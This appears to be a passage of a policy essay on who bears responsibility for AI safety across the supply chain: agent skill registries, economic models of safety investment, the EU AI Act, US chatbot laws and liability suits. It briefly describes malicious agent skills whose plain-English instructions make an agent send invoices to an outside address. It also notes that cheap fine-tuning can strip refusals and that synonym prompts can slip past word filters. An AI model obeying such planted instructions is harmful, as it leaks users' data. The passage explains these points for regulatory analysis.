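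OpenClaw quickly let signed-in users report skills and automatically hid any skill with more than three reports. A few days later it began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. ClawHub approved skills that the scan judged harmless, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also set up daily rescans of active skills, which can catch malware that researchers identify only after a skill is published.

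By mid-February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, although their share of the registry had fallen to about 8%. These figures don't show how well the scanning worked, because the registry was growing fast and the count may include skills that OpenClaw had already removed.

OpenClaw warned that scanning wouldn't catch everything. A skill can do harm with ordinary English, such as an instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an address "for the accountant". A scanner has no malicious program to recognise, and the same instruction might be honest in another company's skill. A human reviewer would have trouble judging it too.

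Apple began with a full review of iPhone apps and had to narrow it in the EU, while ClawHub began with very little review and added malware scanning after attacks. Both ended up checking for malware, which suggests that this is the hardest control to do without, even across quite different kinds of stores.

### What a phone maker can do that a model provider can't

Apple's position is unusually strong because it controls the device. An iPhone checks that an app is notarised before installing it, and can refuse to launch the app later. Apple says that in one month of 2026 it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the approved alternatives.

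A model provider has no such control over the developer's server. If OpenAI discovers that "track parcel" is collecting addresses, it can remove the app from its directory and stop ChatGPT from calling it. It can't switch off the server, delete the addresses, or prevent other assistants from using the same tool, and MCP makes it easy for a developer to offer one server to many assistants. Removing the app still protects people who use only ChatGPT.

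Phone apps share part of this weakness. An app that sends photographs to an AI model on its maker's server may behave quite differently after the maker changes the model, and Apple gets no update to review. Apple can at least block the app on every iPhone once it finds out.

Skills run on the user's own computer, where the harness is the nearest thing to a phone's operating system. It could refuse any skill that a trusted reviewer hadn't signed, and stop running a skill if the reviewer later withdrew the signature. The maker of a closed harness could impose this on all its users, but OpenClaw could only make it the default, since its users can edit the code.

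## Which layer the law holds responsible, and how that changes safety spending

Apple can block a harmful app on every iPhone, but no company has that kind of control over every AI agent. A government can order companies at one or more layers to meet a safety standard, or make them pay when something goes wrong. Those companies respond to one another as well as to the law. If a rule makes a bicycle parts shop responsible for its email agent, the company that supplies the model may spend less on safety, because the shop will have to spend more to compensate.

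### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this problem with an economic model of two companies. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI system, and a "specialist" adapts it for one use. They first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses how safe to make the product, and the specialist can make it safer. A safer product earns more, but each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

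Let *β*₀ be the level of safety the generalist supplies, *β*₁ the final level, and *δ* the generalist's share of the revenue. In the simplest example, the profits are:

Generalist: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

With an equal split and no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The generalist also supplies 0.25, because it knows that supplying less would make the final product less safe and bring in less money. The final safety level is therefore 0.50.

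Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.40. The generalist doesn't have to supply anything, because the specialist must make up the shortfall to stay in business. The generalist's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. The final product is less safe than without the rule. The table applies the formulas to several rules, all with an equal split.

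| Rule | Generalist supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
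| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a rule for the specialist lowers safety if it requires more than 0.375 but less than 0.50. A rule below that range has no effect, and one above it raises safety, mostly at the specialist's expense. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will lower safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets part of it.

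In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They wouldn't reach that outcome on their own, because the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised once the generalist had done its part. A rule that binds both companies makes their promises believable.

Laufer and colleagues illustrate the same effect with one generalist and three specialists, who now choose both the product's performance and its safety. When a rule requires only the specialists to reach a safety level of 1.2, safety falls in two of the three fields and in total. A rule for the generalist alone raises safety slightly in all three. Requiring 0.8 from the generalist and 1.2 from the specialists keeps that improvement and also raises safety in the least safe field. These numbers have no real-world unit, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether a particular rule is too weak.

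### When the provider sets its price after investing

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such backfiring. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before competing for customers.

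Tsoy measures safety spending in training examples. If the provider collects *n* examples and a firm adds *k* of its own, the firm's effective amount of safety data is:

*k* + (*n* + 1)^*ρ*

The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's work. The firm's safety cost per unit sold is *b* divided by the effective amount of data to the power *β*. Here *b* sets the size of the cost, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces it.

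With *n* = 99 and *ρ* = 0.5, the provider's 99 examples give the firm an effective amount of 10. If *b* and *β* are both 1, the safety cost is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10. If the firm adds five examples about its own customers, the cost falls to 1 ÷ 15, or about 0.067.

The five examples each firm adds help only that firm, while the provider's examples help all of them. Suppose there are 25 firms, each example costs $1, and each firm wants an effective amount of 15. If the provider collected 155 examples instead of 99, it would spend $56 more. Each firm would then need to add only about 2.5 examples instead of five, saving the firms about $62 in total. But if the provider can recover only 80% of that saving through higher subscription fees, it gets about $50 back and loses money, so it stops at 99.

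In this example, the provider's underspending makes safety more expensive but doesn't lower it, because the firms make up the difference. If the provider already supplied more safety than the firms would pay for on their own, its underspending would lower safety too. The firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals.

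A weak rule for the firms, such as a required level of 12, has no effect here because they already reach 15. If a regulator requires 18, each firm adds eight examples instead of five, and the provider still collects 99.

Tsoy says the result differs from the earlier one because Laufer and colleagues treat costs more simply and leave out competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, but their companies settle the revenue split before the generalist invests, so the generalist can cut its spending without losing any of its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, so a firm left with more of the work will pay a lower fee. Without regulation, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount whatever it receives, while Tsoy's firms do less when the provider does more and make up the shortfall when it does less.

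Tsoy's timing seems closer to the ordinary API market, where a provider can change its prices and the bicycle shop can leave if the AI model is unsafe. The earlier model better fits a long contract in which a provider takes a fixed share of an application's revenue. A regulator who isn't sure which case applies could set rules for both layers, which raises safety in either case. However, Tsoy warns that very strict rules could make firms give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

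Tsoy also considers the case where firms can use an open-weight model instead. A provider that keeps its customers has to lower its fees but has the same reason to invest. Firms that switch lose the provider's safety training, so in the example each would have to add 14 examples instead of five to reach 15.

Tsoy finds that safety spending and profits don't change if a government moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, because the provider charges higher fees to cover its new liability. This result holds only if the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, and if all of them can pay what they owe.

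A fraudster meets neither condition. Hua and Spier's model implies that making the provider liable matters much more when the harmful firm can't or won't pay. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only the smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces, so the results offer little guidance on who should be responsible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

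### The AI Act's duties for model providers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them. *Open source and AI*, from inno3, explains that a general-purpose model has to handle a wide range of tasks and be trained at large scale, so a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risks must also test it, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*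 (2026).

Developers who release models under free and open-source licences don't have to supply most of the documentation the EU AI Act requires, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns them that such exemptions "are not blank cheques". The maker of a very powerful open-weight model has the same systemic-risk duties as a company that hosts its model. It can test the model and filter its training data before release, but it can't see or stop what people do with their copies.

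Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens, which could be enough to remove its refusals, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or about one 500,000th of the threshold.

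The computing threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large AI companies. But because it is based on computing rather than danger, a person who removes a model's safety training normally takes on no duties as a model provider. They may still be responsible for a system built with the altered model.

The guidelines are stricter when a model's maker has clearly excluded the EU. A company that builds such a model into a product for sale there counts as the model's provider, so it can't avoid the rules by choosing a supplier that doesn't follow them.

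### Who becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The Act's most detailed rules for applications cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Suppose the bicycle shop sets up its email agent to rank 80 candidates for a mechanic's job. The supplier sold the agent for customer service, but the shop has now given it a high-risk purpose.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The original provider no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence ruling this out in the agent's terms could therefore leave the shop without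 documents it needs.

The shop can see whom the agent rejects and can stop using it, so it makes sense to give the shop this duty. The shop also can't avoid the duty by changing its model or harness, because the duty depends on what the agent is for. But the eight people at this bicycle parts shop may not be able to tell whether the ranking is fair, and their suppliers hold most of the information they need.

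Companies that sell parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the necessary information and assistance. The European Commission's *Recital 89* exempts people who publish free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, and only encourages them to document their work. A paid agent platform would therefore have to help the shop, while the maintainers of a free framework such as LangChain would not. The exemption is reasonable, because volunteers can't negotiate a contract with everyone who downloads their software. But a business that moves to a free harness keeps all its own duties and loses a supplier that had to help it meet them.

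None of this binds the shop yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) puts the delay at up to 16 months. The new dates match those that members of the European Parliament proposed in March, as described in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*:

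- Systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and border control, must comply from December 2, 2027.
- Systems covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices, must comply from August 2, 2028.

Until December 2027, the EU will regulate the makers of powerful models more heavily than most of the companies that use them. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a rule that applied only to the model's maker raised safety slightly. After that date, both layers will have duties if a high-risk system uses a model with systemic risk. If it uses a smaller model, nearly all the safety requirements will fall on the company that builds the system, and the model's maker will mostly have to supply documents. The warning about weak downstream rules is most relevant to systems built on these smaller models.

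Changing suppliers can also change who supervises a system. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying model. It would therefore generally supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise an agent that the bicycle shop built on the same OpenAI model. The Commission also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok in X. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that only the AI Office supervises, and the Office must answer within four months.

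One set of rules for applications did begin on schedule, in August. Chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with AI, and companies must label deepfakes. A chatbot's developer can easily check whether it has this notice, and can add one whichever model the chatbot uses. The exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this duty.

### The ban on nudification

The EU's ban took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

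The ban applies to a provider that intends its system to make such material. It also applies to a provider with a different purpose if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make the material and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This second condition could cover a general image generator whose maker never advertised it for nudification.

The European Union lists precautions at several layers of the stack. A developer can remove harmful images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, watch for abuse, and act on complaints. The precautions have to match current best practice and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. They also have to withstand foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant technical changes. A hosted service that blocks the word "naked" but gives the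 same result for "without clothes" would probably fail that test.

Hosted providers can see misuse and stop it, so they can do the most to comply. If people report a way around a downloadable system's safeguards, the EU expects its maker to make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system. The maker could publish a safer version, but people could keep the old one.

The ban covers AI systems, so it's unclear how it applies to someone who uploads only model weights to a hub. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A clear answer would help because many nudification services build on models that other people published.

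A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make the prohibited material on purpose, so a photographer who gets such an image by accident hasn't broken it. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, so criminal law has to deal with a teenager who runs a model at home to make fake nude pictures of a classmate.

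The ban mainly sets out duties for the providers and users of AI systems, not for app stores, web hosts and card networks that only help nudification services find customers or collect money. It does help those companies justify cutting off a service, since they can cite a law instead of their own judgement. But someone who runs a website anonymously from outside the EU can ignore a large fine until one of the site's suppliers withdraws.

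### Companion chatbots and age checks in the United States

Some American states place responsibility on the operator, the company that offers a chatbot to users. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a similar procedure and publish it. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes bots that only handle customer service,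 so the bicycle shop's agent wouldn't be covered.

The operator is the company best placed to see this kind of harm, because it has the whole conversation and usually an account history. It can also interrupt with a crisis line's number. An operator that switches to a downloaded model still has its duties, because they come from offering the service. But a user can avoid these protections by running a companion program at home, where there may be no operator.

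But California's extra protections for children depend on a user's age, which an operator may not know. Operators could get that information through app-store laws. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later with SB 2420. The Texas law requires stores to verify every user's age group, get a parent's consent before a child downloads or buys an app, and pass the age group to the app's developer.

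On December 23, 2025, a federal judge blocked the Texas law, SB 2420, nine days before it was due to take effect. The judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment and compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether the law was constitutional, and Texas appealed. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites check ages, but SB 2420 covered nearly every app, including ones for news and homework.

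California's AB 1043, which as enacted applies from January 2027, is less intrusive. The person setting up a device for a child enters the child's age or birth date, and the operating system passes an age range to apps that request it. Nobody has to show identification. This can work well when a parent sets up the phone, but teenagers who set up their own can lie about their age.

A chatbot's operator can see the conversation but may not know the user's age. A store or operating system can supply the age, though it has no access to the conversation. Dividing the work between them therefore makes sense, provided the operator acts on the age it receives. Rules for stores don't cover a developer who offers the same chatbot through a website. An age signal from the operating system could eventually cover more of the ways people reach a chatbot, but only if browsers and websites used it too.

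### When a court can reach the supplier

A victim can also sue a company further up the chain. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed money, staff and AI technology to the app's development.

Google asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims against it, but in May 2025 the judge allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was responsible. Lawsuits over ChatGPT raise a different issue because OpenAI makes both the model and the app.

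Under a widely followed rule in American product law, a company that sells a component isn't liable just because somebody builds a dangerous product with it. The company can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially helped integrate the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. A provider that sells the same API to everyone therefore has a stronger defence than one whose engineers helped design a companion app.

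This rule can discourage providers from helping customers with safety. A provider whose engineers spend a week fixing a customer's crisis procedure may learn about a danger and become more involved in the product, so a cautious lawyer might advise sending the customer a manual instead. Courts could reduce this problem by treating reasonable safety advice as evidence of care rather than as a reason to hold the provider responsible.

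Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies at every layer, whether they developed, modified or used an AI system, from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt, will give injured people a clearer claim. It treats software as a product. A person can seek compensation from the maker of a defective product and, if a defective component made it unsafe, from the component's maker too. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not every kind of loss.

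The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the result. If a companion app replaces a paid model with a free one from volunteers, an injured user can still sue the app's maker but may lose the chance to sue a wealthier supplier. The app's maker then has more reason to test the model itself, unless it has so little money that the risk of a large judgment wouldn't deter it.
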